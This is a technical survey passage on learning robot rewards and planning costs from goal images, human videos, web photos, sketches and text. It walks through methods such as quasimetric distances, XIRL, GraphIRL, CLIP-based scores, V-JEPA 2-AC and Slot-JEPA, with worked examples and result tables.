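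Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, proved that across all possible environments, the distances that correspond to the best possible returns are exactly the quasimetrics. Restricting the learned distance to quasimetrics therefore excludes no correct answers, but requiring it to be symmetric does exclude some.

The training method pushes the embeddings of random pairs of states as far apart as possible, but doesn't let the distance across any recorded step exceed that step's cost, which is typically 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states then can't exceed the length of any recorded route between them, so pushing them apart makes it equal to the length of the shortest route. In the same way, if several chains connect two objects, the shortest chain determines how far apart someone can pull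 them. The method can join steps from different recordings, so the distance doesn't have to include one demonstrator's pauses and detours. No recorded route leads from a broken egg back to a whole one, so nothing limits the distance in that direction.

*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this distance is undiscounted. A step of progress therefore counts the same however far away the goal is. A goal 100 steps away is at a distance of 100, whereas VIP's target would be 43.4.

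Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of letting distance depend on direction in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Gravity makes some changes much easier than their reverse. They trained agents on recordings of random driving and scored them on a scale where 100 is the score with perfect knowledge of the environment. Over nine goals, agents with the quasimetric scored 85.6, compared with 73.3 for agents trained in the same way with a symmetric distance. For the usual goal at the top of the hill, the quasimetric agents scored 95.9 and the symmetric-distance agents scored 96.1.

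The gap may vanish for the hilltop because the agent only uses distances towards that one point. A symmetric embedding can get those right even if it gets distances away from the hilltop wrong. A robot with one fixed goal image may likewise lose little from symmetry, while one that must reach many goals probably loses more.

The quasimetric method also learned faster than the alternatives on simulated robot-arm tasks with images as observations. Its proof assumes that the current observation determines the result of each action. A single image often doesn't contain enough information for that, so the proof doesn't cover these results. In these experiments, the method learned from data from the agent's own environment. VIP's distances capture the direction of events less accurately, but VIP learns them from human videos, which require no robot.

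## Goal images from other bodies, the web and sketches

VIP learned from human videos, but its goal images came from the robot's own camera. To take such a picture, somebody usually has to do the task first. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, argue that this requirement defeats the purpose of an autonomous robot. They would rather let the user find a photograph of an open microwave online, or sketch the goal. Edwards and colleagues had a similar aim in 2017, but their comparator needed matched pairs of images from the two domains.

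Without matched pairs, a comparator has to rely on something that stays the same when the domain changes. The designers of the 2016 robot face chose to compare movement, but in most later methods a network learns what to compare. Some of these methods use the order of events, since a glass is half full before it is full, whoever pours the drink. Others use general visual concepts, in the hope that a network trained on millions of photographs represents "open" in much the same way for a picture from the web and a view from the robot's camera.

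### Stages of a task from a dozen videos

Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, raise two objections to using a single target image. The agent may succeed at the task without producing a view that resembles the image. The image also doesn't show which of its features matter, so an agent could learn to match the shadows on a door and ignore whether the door is open. Several videos of the same task help with both problems, because a feature that appears at the same stage of every video is more likely to matter.

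The researchers used a smartphone to record about a dozen training videos for each of two tasks, opening a door and pouring a liquid. They passed every frame through an image classifier already trained on ImageNet and kept about 1.45 million numbers from its inner layers. A program then cut each video into a chosen number of segments so that the frames within a segment were as similar as possible. Suppose one of the numbers is 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 over six frames. Cutting after the third frame leaves two segments with little variation, while any other cut mixes low and high values. The program considers all the numbers at once by minimising their average standard deviation within segments.

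Each segment counts as a stage of the task, and a simple classifier learns to recognise each stage from a single frame. The reward leaves out the first stage, where the agent starts, and doubles the weight from each stage to the next:

R = 2R₂ + 4R₃ + 8R₄ + …

Here Rᵢ is the output of the classifier for stage i. If the classifiers work perfectly, an agent in the second of three stages earns 2 per step and an agent in the third earns 4. The agent keeps earning 2 on its way to the third stage, so it loses no reward by moving on. In the 2017 maze, by contrast, the agent had to give up the hallway's reward to reach the room.

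Sermanet and colleagues measured how well the stages their classifiers detected in new videos overlapped with stages that a person had marked. With two stages, the overlap was 75% for the door and 69% for pouring, against 34% and 31% for random guesses. With three stages, the overlap fell to about 54% and 50%. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the liquid was as transparent as the glass.

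These rewards were still good enough to train a physical robot arm to open a door. After 11 rounds of 10 attempts each, the arm opened it consistently. It learned about as fast as an arm whose reward came from a motion sensor on the door handle, even when the training videos showed only human hands. But a person had first guided the arm through an imperfect version of the movement, which already worked about 10% of the time. The reward therefore had to separate the better attempts from many similar ones, which is easier than getting an untrained arm to the handle.

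### Checkpoints from a YouTube video

Longer tasks have too many stages for this approach. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs through rooms full of traps and needs about 100 steps to score the first points. An agent that explores at random almost never scores them. YouTube has many recordings of people who do, but these differ from the agent's screen in size, colour and resolution, and some have text or a picture of the person playing on top.

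Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, trained an encoder on three YouTube videos per game, using two prediction tasks. In the first, a network predicts how far apart two frames of the same video are, using six ranges: 0, 1, 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 20, or 21 to 200 frames. In the second, it predicts the distance between a frame and a snippet of sound in the same way. Atari games play particular sounds when the player jumps or picks up an item, so the second task encourages the encoder to represent those events, although the agent itself receives no sound.

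Neither task compares one video with another, but a single encoder had to solve both tasks for all the videos, and the researchers expected this to push it towards features that the videos share. To check, they took a frame from one video, found its nearest neighbour in a second video, and then found that frame's nearest neighbour back in the first. An ideal encoder would return to the starting frame. Theirs came back to within one frame 44% of the time, compared with 30.5% for raw pixels. When the loop went through three videos, the figures were 27.5% and 8.4%.

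For the reward, the researchers took one more video and placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame. The agent earned 0.5 when the cosine similarity between the centred embeddings of its view and a checkpoint rose above 0.5. Only the next two checkpoints counted at any time. A ten-minute video of 9,000 frames has about 560 checkpoints, worth a total reward of about 280. The agent could collect each checkpoint only once, so it gained nothing by standing still or going in circles. The restriction to two checkpoints probably also explains why an encoder that misplaced more than half the frames was good enough, because it only had to match the agent's view to the right checkpoint out of two rather than out of 560.

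| Score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint reward plus game points | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
| Best earlier agent with demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human player | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

The first two rows show the best policy's results for each game. Even without the game's own points, the agent beat the average player on all three games. When checkpoints were compared by pixels instead of the learned embedding, the agent scored about 17,000 in Private Eye and made no progress in the other two games, so the embedding was essential.

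The average player is a fairly weak standard here, because the people in the videos were experts. Those who played *Private Eye* scored between 101,500 and 101,800, and the agent came close to those scores by following their route. This works because everyone plays the same game with the same character. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers tried three videos as the source of checkpoints, and the one that looked least like the agent's screen gave the highest score, so differences in appearance did little harm. The agent still needed someone to show it the whole route, which is much more information than a picture of the end.

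### Aligning videos of different bodies

A demonstrator's route is less useful to an agent with a different body. To put five pens in a cup, a person would probably scoop them all up at once, but a robot with two fingers has to move them one at a time, so it would never pass the person's checkpoints. Both still start with an empty cup and end with a full one.

This example comes from Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, who trained an encoder on videos of several bodies doing the same task. They turned the round trip between videos into a training signal, using a method called temporal cycle-consistency that Debidatta Dwibedi and others had introduced in 2019. Nearest neighbours don't work for training, because a small change to the encoder usually leaves the nearest frame the same. The method therefore uses a blend. Let a be the embedding of frame t in the first video, and b₁, b₂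 and so on the embeddings of the second video's frames. The blend is the average of the b's with weights proportional to

exp(−‖a − bₖ‖²),

so that near frames count for much more than distant ones. The same formula, applied to the blend and the frames of the first video, gives the probability of returning to each of those frames. If μ is the average frame number under these probabilities, the loss is (μ − t)².

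Suppose the first video has five frames and the trip starts at frame 5, where the task is done. If the embedding mostly records which body is in view, all the frames of the other video are about equally far away. The blend is an average of the whole video, and the trip might return to each of the five frames with equal probability, giving μ = 3 and a loss of 4. If the embedding records how much of the task is done, the trip might return to frame 5 with probability 0.9 and frame 4 with probability 0.1, giving μ = 4.9 and a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours features that change in the same order for every body, without needing labels for which body is in a video or which frames correspond.

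The goal g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the videos. The reward for an observation o is

r = −‖φ(o) − g‖²/κ,

where κ is the average distance between the videos' first frames and g, which keeps the rewards in a convenient range. This is the negative distance from earlier sections, squared and rescaled, with an average in place of a single goal image. Averaging over several bodies should also remove some of what is peculiar to each.

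Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated sweeping task seen from above, in which an agent pushes three objects into a zone. The agent was a short, medium or long stick, or a round gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all three objects at once, so its demonstrations took 48 steps on average, compared with 111 for the gripper. For each test the researchers trained the encoder on three of the bodies, with 1,000 demonstrations each, and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. The new body learned faster with this reward than with any other learned reward they tried, including a goal classifier, which is a network that learns from images of success to output the probability that an observation shows success. In some cases it also learned faster than with the simulator's true reward, which only counted the objects in the zone.

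Although the reward came from images, the policies in this test received the positions of the agent and the objects, and each object's distance from the zone, rather than images. The access claim therefore held for the reward, but the agent as a whole still depended on internal variables.

In a second test, the encoder learned from real videos of people pushing an object, and its reward helped a simulated robot arm learn the same task faster than an earlier method that required people to match up frames by hand. On a drawer task, the reward gave partial credit to a failed attempt in which the arm moved to the drawer and ran into it. That would help an arm that has never come near a drawer, but the arm might learn to collect the partial credit without finishing the task. The researchers plotted the rewards for this task but did not report a policy trained on them, and they had not yet tried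 the method on a physical robot.

### When the videos look different

The human videos in that test looked fairly similar to the simulated scene. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) found in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that XIRL does much worse when the videos and the scene look different. They trained the encoder on the original sweeping task, then used XIRL's reward on a version with random changes in appearance. The reward led to success in 56% of attempts with the long stick and 35% with the gripper.

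GraphIRL discards appearance before it aligns the videos. An object detector draws a box around each object and the hand. The encoder receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres, and combines them across every pair of objects. The training loss and reward formula are essentially the same as XIRL's. With this change, success rose to 99% for the long stick and 58% for the gripper.

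The researchers then recorded people reaching for a target and putting a peg in a box, and took videos of people pushing objects from the dataset that Zakka and colleagues had used. The objects and settings looked nothing like the robot's. Unlike the earlier methods, they say, theirs added no reward from the simulator. They trained policies in simulation and moved them to a physical arm, which made 15 attempts at each task:

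| Success on the physical arm | XIRL | GraphIRL | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 26% | 86% | 93% |
| Push a cube to a target | 27% | 60% | 47% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 53% | 60% |

GraphIRL succeeded in nine of 15 attempts at pushing and the hand-written reward in seven, which is too few attempts to show that GraphIRL is better. The simulation is better evidence, since the policy there succeeded in 83% of attempts with GraphIRL, 51% with the hand-written reward and 19% with XIRL. XIRL did poorly because it gave low rewards even to successful attempts, whose embeddings were still far from those of the human videos' last frames.

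GraphIRL gains this robustness but gives up the advantage of needing only camera images. During training, the researchers computed the boxes from the objects' positions in the simulator instead of running the detector on the robot's camera images. A detector could presumably supply the boxes, but its errors would then affect the reward. The method also assumes that only the positions of objects matter, a decision that using a goal image was supposed to make unnecessary. That assumption suits pushing, but a box around a glass is the same whether the glass is full or empty. The designer still has less to do than with a hand-written reward, because the network learns from the videos how the positions relate to progress.

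### When some of the videos show failures

XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested what happens when this is false. They used the same sweeping task, with 200 demonstrations for each of three bodies. Equal numbers of demonstrations ended with zero, one, two and three objects in the zone. They then used the learned reward to train the fourth body, a medium stick.

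Failures could stop the average of the last frames from representing the goal, and they could teach the encoder to align videos that don't share the same stages. To isolate the second problem, the researchers computed the goal embedding from real successes. The agent still failed completely and hardly ever got an object near the zone. With 200 successful demonstrations per body, the same method had taught it to sweep in all three objects and had even done better than the true reward.

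This probably happens because the loss pulls the end of a failed video towards the end of a successful one, since both are last frames. In an example that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the reward rose sharply towards the end of a failed attempt. Correct examples of the goal can't fix this, because the encoder has learned to place failures close to success.

The researchers tried several ways of adding human judgement. In one, people sort the videos by quality, and the encoder aligns only videos from the same group. In another, people compare pairs of videos, and a network learns a reward that agrees with their choices. Both worked much better than XIRL on the mixed videos, but neither matched XIRL on successful ones. Sorting needed about 600 ratings, and the other method needed 5,000 comparisons. A program produced these judgements from the true reward. Real people make mistakes, so their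 judgements would probably lead to worse results.

Their study also casts doubt on a common way of checking a learned reward, which is to see whether it ranks finished attempts correctly.

| Reward | Pairs of attempts ranked correctly | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from 5,000 comparisons | 85% | Good |
| XIRL, successful videos | 84% | Best |
| Goal classifier | 76% | Poor |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 75% | Worst |
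| XIRL, mixed videos sorted by quality | 71% | Good |

The sorted version ranked fewer pairs correctly than plain XIRL on the same videos, yet it trained a far better policy. A ranking compares the total rewards of whole attempts, but an agent in training chooses between small changes to its behaviour and may find a few high-reward states that hardly affect those totals. The 2017 test of goal retrieval was misleading in a similar way.

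All the methods based on the order of events also need separate videos and a separately trained encoder or classifiers for each task, such as sweeping, pouring or opening a door. They therefore don't satisfy the rewriting claim that a new goal needs only a new picture.

### Photographs from the web and hand-drawn sketches

Cui and colleagues avoid training altogether by using general-purpose encoders as they are. They ask the user for two pictures, such as a closed microwave and an open one. Let G₀ and G₁ be these pictures, X₀ the robot's first view and Xₜ its current view. The score is

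cosine similarity of φ(Xₜ) − φ(X₀) and φ(G₁) − φ(G₀).

This method compares the change in the robot's view with the change the user wants. Anything that stays the same within each pair of pictures, such as the colour of a stranger's kitchen, should largely cancel out.

The drawer embeddings from earlier show why this helps. The robot's own views are (0, 4, 3) for closed, (3, 2, 3) for half open and (4, 0, 3) for open. Suppose two photographs from the web give (2, 5, 20) for a closed drawer and (6, 1, 20) for an open one, where the 20 reflects a different kitchen. If we compare the robot's views directly with the second photograph, the half-open drawer wrongly scores higher, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 against 0.80 for the open one. The change between the photographs is (4, −4, 0), and the robot's change from closed is (3, −2, 0) for half open and (4, −4, 0) for open. Comparing these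 changes instead gives 0.98 for half open and 1 for open, which is the correct order.

However, cosine similarity ignores the size of a change. A barely open drawer with the embedding (1, 3, 3) has changed by (1, −1, 0) and also scores 1. The score can show that a robot is moving in the right direction, but may not show when it should stop.

To test the score, Cui and colleagues used recordings of a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, including failed attempts. They ranked the frames by their similarity to a goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. The three encoders were CLIP and two networks trained on ImageNet, one with labels (ResNet50) and one without (MoCo).

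| Goal | ResNet50 | MoCo | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of the same kitchen | 77.7% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Photographs from the web | 29.9% | 43.3% | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 24.8% | 29.3% | 41.9% |
| Text | not possible | not possible | 9.8% |

Picking frames at random would give 11.4%. Web photographs and drawings therefore carry usable information about the goal, but much less than an image from the same kitchen. These figures are for recordings of a single task. When the recordings covered all the kitchen tasks, CLIP's results fell to 77% for images from the same kitchen, 37% for web photographs and 17% for drawings.

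The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With web photographs, CLIP scored 92% for opening the microwave but only 18% and 13% for turning on two burners. Opening a microwave door changes much more of the picture than turning a knob does. With drawings, CLIP scored 98% for one cabinet door and 0% for another. A user could not know in advance whether CLIP would score high or low on a new task.

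It is also unclear which encoder the user should pick. The researchers repeated the test on real videos of people opening things such as fridges, laptops and boxes, using a goal from one of the videos. ResNet50 and MoCo each scored about 90%, while CLIP, the best encoder in the simulated kitchen, scored 47%.

Finally, Cui and colleagues used the score as a reward, with web photographs as goals. A policy trained on the recorded attempts, using the score to decide which to favour, reached 91% of an expert's performance. A policy that copied all the recordings equally reached 81%, about the same as the recordings themselves. This shows that a web photograph can improve a policy, but the result applies to goal images with high similarity scores, which somebody has to select. The recordings also already contained successful attempts, so the robot didn't have to discover anything by following the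 score.

On paper, this method comes closer than any other so far to meeting all three claims about hand-written parameters. The score uses no internal variables, a new goal needs only new pictures, and the encoder needs no training. However, the method is less accurate. Cui and colleagues say the arm often has to be out of the camera's view, because the score is sensitive to anything that covers the object. They also limit the method to tasks with an obvious visual change that doesn't depend on location, which rules out putting a cup on a particular shelf.

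Newer encoders have not solved the first of these problems. In 2026, Sakib and colleagues found that the arm also dominated the distances they measured, even with goal images from the same domain. Schaffer and colleagues also used only same-domain goals that year, although their encoder was general enough that it could in principle have compared photographs from anywhere.

### Goals in words

A sentence is even easier to supply than a sketch, and CLIP can compare it with an image directly. But in the kitchen test, CLIP with text goals did slightly worse than random choice. Chang and colleagues had similar trouble when they used CLIP to reward robots for following transcribed commands. CLIP was trained on still pictures, and nothing in that training required it to score a half-open drawer between a closed one and an open one.

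*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds that missing order by combining CLIP's training with VIP's. It starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on EpicKitchen, a set of 90,000 short first-person clips of people working in their kitchens, each with a written description. VIP's loss puts the frames of each clip in order, and CLIP's loss places the last frame close to its description and far from the other descriptions. Together, the two losses should make the distance from a frame to the description shrink as the task progresses.

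The two losses are more closely related than they look. Put a description in place of the goal image in VIP's loss, so that d is the distance from a frame to the description. If each video consists of nothing but its last frame, repeated, then all the frames of a video in the loss are the same picture, and the loss becomes

(1 − γ) × mean d + log mean exp(−(1 − γ)d) + 1.

The first part pulls each picture towards its own description. The second averages over pictures from all the videos and pushes them away from that description. Apart from the constant, this is the loss CLIP uses, so CLIP's training is a special case of VIP's in which nothing in the videos moves. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that their loss is a natural way to adapt CLIP to robots.

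The distance to both kinds of goal could fall as the task progressed in new videos of people and robots, even though the encoder's training data contained no robots. Ma and colleagues also report that the rewards worked better than earlier language-based rewards when a program used them to plan a robot's movements. But they don't expect training on human videos to be enough for every home. The same loss can adapt the encoder to a particular robot and its surroundings, using a small set of videos recorded there, with descriptions. Somebody has to record those videos, so the user is again supplying examples of the task in the robot's own domain.

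## Planning towards a goal image with a learned world model

A robot can also use the distance to a goal image for planning, rather than as a reward for learning a policy for the task. Before each move, a program uses a world model to predict the embedding that each possible action would lead to, then picks the action whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal image's.

Srinivas and colleagues used such a planner only to train their encoder, and Ma and colleagues planned in the simulator itself. A physical robot can plan in the same way by using a world model learned from recordings.

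Planning avoids some of the difficulties with rewards. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the planner's choice, so it doesn't matter whether the scores are positive or negative. A new goal image also requires no further training.

### One round of planning

Suppose a camera watches from above as a robot moves around a room. To keep the numbers simple, let the embedding of each view be the robot's position. The robot is at (0, 0), and the goal image shows it at (4, 0). The cost is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two lists of numbers.

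| Action | Predicted embedding | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Up | (0, 1) | 5 |
| Left | (−1, 0) | 5 |

The planner picks the move to the right. If the wheels slip and the robot reaches only (0.8, 0), the next camera image shows this, and the planner plans again from there. Replanning after every move keeps small prediction errors from adding up.

A real arm can move by any amount in any direction, so the planner can't list every action. A common solution is the cross-entropy method, which draws actions at random, keeps the best few and draws the next batch around them. If the planner tries moves of −1, 0.5, 2 and 3 to the right and keeps 2 and 3 as the best two, the next batch centres on 2.5 with a spread of 0.5. After several rounds, the batch usually narrows to a good action.

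### V-JEPA 2-AC

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used this approach to control physical robot arms. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design in which a network predicts embeddings instead of pixels. Their system, V-JEPA 2-AC, works as follows:

1. A video encoder with about a billion parameters learns from more than a million hours of video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. The researchers then freeze it.
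2. A second network, the predictor, has about 300 million parameters. It receives the embedding of the current frame, the gripper's current position, orientation and opening, and an action that changes them. It learns to predict the embedding of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.
3. To plan, the program encodes the camera's current view and the goal image. The cross-entropy method then searches for the actions that minimise the L1 distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's.
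4. The arm carries out the first action, which can move the gripper by up to about 13 cm. The program takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset of people operating Franka arms by remote control. They used no labels for the task or for success, and they included failed attempts. Nobody has to measure the objects' positions, because the cost compares only embeddings, but the predictor also needs the gripper's pose from the robot's own sensors.

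The researchers tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that don't appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that also receives a goal image but learns by copying recorded actions.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
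| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The arm did much better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though it has to grasp the box before placing it. The two tests presumably differed in their set-up or in what counted as success.

In one of the labs, the researchers also planned with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it tried ten times as many candidate actions in each round of the search. Both planned only one action ahead.

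The pick-and-place tasks needed three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the last for 4. With only the final image, a planner that looks one action ahead might move the arm straight to the destination without the object, because that would make the view more like the picture. The extra images serve the same purpose as partial-progress terms in a hand-written reward, and someone has to choose the stages and how long each lasts.

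Assran and colleagues describe three limitations:

- The system is sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's base is often out of view, so the predictor can't always tell which way an action will move the arm in the picture. The researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked for all the experiments.
- Planning many steps ahead is difficult, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.
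- The system needs a goal image, while a user might find it more natural to state the goal in words.

### A wall between the robot and the goal

Now suppose the robot has reached (2, 0), and a wall separates it from the goal at (4, 0). The only gap is further up, between (2, 2) and (3, 2). The predictor models the wall, so it correctly predicts that moving right will leave the robot where it is.

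| Action | Predicted embedding | Distance to the goal | Steps still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Up | (2, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| Left | (1, 0) | 3 | 7 |

The planner keeps choosing to push against the wall, because every move that changes the robot's position increases its straight-line distance to the goal. The robot is stuck in a local minimum of the cost. If the cost counted the steps needed to reach the goal instead, the planner would choose to move up.

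The planner could also escape by looking five moves ahead. Going up twice, right once and down twice leads to (3, 0), at a distance of 1. But with four possible moves at each step, there are 1,024 plans of that length.

A faulty predictor can produce the same behaviour. If it had never learned about walls, it would predict that moving right leads to (3, 0), and the robot would push against the wall just as before. To tell the two faults apart, one can compare the predicted distance with the distance measured in the camera's next image. The measured distance is 2 in either case, but the prediction was also 2 if the comparator is at fault and 1 if the predictor is.

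### Planning costs that count steps

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited success of JEPA planners to local minima in the function the planners minimize. They trained an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings approximates the number of steps between the views, with later steps discounted.

The training data came from random movements, which rarely follow the shortest route, so the loss penalizes overestimates of the distance more than underestimates. Suppose the current estimate for a view is 10 steps. If a recorded move leads to a view 6 steps from the goal, the estimate should be at most 7. If another leads to a view 12 steps away, that move gives an estimate of 13, but it may have been a bad move. The loss multiplies each squared error by a weight, which might be 0.9 when the current estimate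 is too long and 0.1 when it is too short, so good moves influence the estimate much more than bad ones.

The researchers tested planners in a room divided by a wall with a door, and in small mazes. The table compares their encoder with one trained the usual way, by predicting the next embedding. The last row uses a quasimetric, a distance that can depend on the direction of travel.

| Distance used for planning | Wall, small moves | Wall, large moves | Maze |
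|---|---|---|---|
| Usual embedding | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Step-based, Euclidean | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Step-based, quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |

These results suggest that the comparator was at fault, but they don't isolate its effect, because a new encoder also needs a new predictor, and the new embeddings may be easier or harder to predict. The quasimetric helped even where the number of steps is the same in both directions, so Destrade and colleagues think it helped by making the network more flexible. They attribute the remaining failures to inaccurate distances between far-apart views, which appear together too rarely in the training data.

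Bai and Xiong (2026) offer a cleaner comparison in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* because they tried two planning objectives with the same encoder and predictor. They started from a world model called LeWorldModel and added a network that learns from the order of frames in recordings to estimate the number of steps from one embedding to another. They also trained the predictor to stay accurate over five steps.

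In a two-room navigation task, planning with the new model succeeded in 100% of attempts using the learned step count and 99% using plain Euclidean distance, compared with 97.4% for LeWorldModel. The learned step count itself therefore contributed little.

The costs differed much more on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The learned cost tracked the true number of steps better than Euclidean distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79. Yet planning with the learned cost succeeded in only 69% of attempts, against 86% with Euclidean distance. The predictor was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the cost.

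Nearly all the failures with the learned cost came after the agent had touched the block. Bai and Xiong argue that the last adjustments to the block's position and angle depend on local geometry, which Euclidean distance preserves better. Mendonca and colleagues' results for body poses suggest the same. Using the learned cost far from the block and Euclidean distance near it gave 77.6%, still below Euclidean distance alone.

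Bai and Xiong raised success on a task with a robot arm and a cube from LeWorldModel's 68% to 82.2%. The cost was Euclidean distance throughout, so the gain came from the embedding, the predictor or both. The predictor probably matters a lot, since removing the training for five-step accuracy lowered success on Push-T from 85.3% to 60%. A designer who uses this method still has to choose a cost for each task, so it doesn't satisfy the tuning claim.

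### Slot-JEPA changes the predictor and the cost

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, changed both parts and tested some of the changes separately. They started from V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the encoder that Assran and colleagues used. V-JEPA 2.1 divides an image into patches, and the usual cost compares each predicted patch with the goal patch in the same place. Once an object no longer overlaps its target position, this cost hardly changes with the distance between them, as with the white square on a black grid.

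Slot-JEPA instead describes a scene with 16 slots. Each slot is an embedding for some of the scene's content, such as an object or part of the background, and has a mask showing where that content appears in each frame. The new cost measures how far the predicted masks would have to move to match those in the goal image. Each of the white square's nine pixels has to move the full distance, and adds the square of that distance to the cost. A gap of 3 pixels gives a cost of 9 × 9 = 81 and a gap of 15 gives 9 × 225 = 2,025, whereas pixel distance was 4.24 in both cases.

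The new predictor has a memory of earlier moves in the same scene. For each prediction, it retrieves examples in which the robot and objects were in similar positions, while the old predictor uses only the most recent frames. Each test on the robot arm began with a few random actions, so the memory was never empty.

Wen and colleagues tested three versions on a simulated Franka arm, with up to two goal images per task.

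| Task | Old predictor, patch cost | New predictor, patch cost | Full Slot-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 13 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Pick up | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Rotate | 6 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Place | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| All | 35.2% | 58.3% | 86.1% |

The first two versions use the same patch features and the same goal cost, so the rise from 35.2% to 58.3% shows that the old predictor caused some of the failures. However, on the rotating and placing tasks, both versions used the target's true position to steer the search when the gripper was more than 30 cm from its target. Those two tasks account for 19 of the 25 extra successes, so the 58.3% was not achieved from goal images alone. The full system did not receive this help.

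The comparator was also part of the problem. To test it without the predictor, Wen and colleagues computed the cost from real camera images after each move and checked whether it fell as the gripper approached its target pose. For the two fixed cameras, the rank correlation between the cost and the gripper's distance from that pose was 0.35 and 0.41 with the old predictor's patch cost, and 0.79 and 0.89 with Slot-JEPA. The measure isn't ideal because it is based on the gripper's position, so a cost that tracked the cup and ignored the arm would score badly.

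Further tests in flat simulated environments suggest that the main fault depends on the task. The rooms and mazes had new layouts, and the second pushing task had new object shapes. Every version in this table uses slots.

| Version | Two rooms | Maze | Push a T | Push new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-JEPA | 90% | 96% | 92% | 58% |
| Old type of predictor | 94% | 98% | 76% | 40% |
| No transport cost | 78% | 90% | 82% | 50% |

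In the rooms and mazes, the old type of predictor did at least as well as the new one, but removing the transport cost lowered success. In the pushing tasks, both changes mattered, the predictor more than the transport cost. That seems reasonable, since it is easier to predict where a moving dot will go than how a block will turn when pushed at a corner.

For the rooms and mazes, Wen and colleagues also raised the cost when the path between a mask's current position and its target crosses an obstacle. The program treats slots that hardly move as obstacles. This added cost addresses the wall problem directly, but it builds in a designer's assumption that stationary things block the way. The researchers switched it off for the pushing tasks.

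A planner can also fail because its embedding leaves out something the task depends on. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, trained a world model whose embeddings also had to encode physical measurements, such as positions and velocities. The planner still minimized the distance to the goal image's embedding. Training the same model with these measurements raised success from 83% to 98% on Push-T and from 63% to 85% on a task with a jointed arm. The measurements are needed only during training, and the robot plans from images alone.

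### Rewarding the predicted next step

A predicted embedding can also replace the goal image. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on recordings of robots and people successfully handling objects. Given a written instruction and the last few frames, the network predicts what the embedding will be half a second later if the attempt is going well. The reward depends on how closely the actual change in the embedding matches the predicted change.

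Let a be the cosine similarity between the two changes, and let m be the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one. The reward is

r = a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the network predicts that the drawer's embedding will change by (1, −1, 0).

| What the robot does | Actual change | a | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer as predicted | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
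| Opens it twice as fast | (2, −2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Barely moves it | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | −0.17 |
| Pushes it closed | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Cui and colleagues' score ignored the size of a change, but this formula gives a penalty when a drawer barely moves. It also penalises a robot for working faster than the demonstrators, which could discourage quicker methods.

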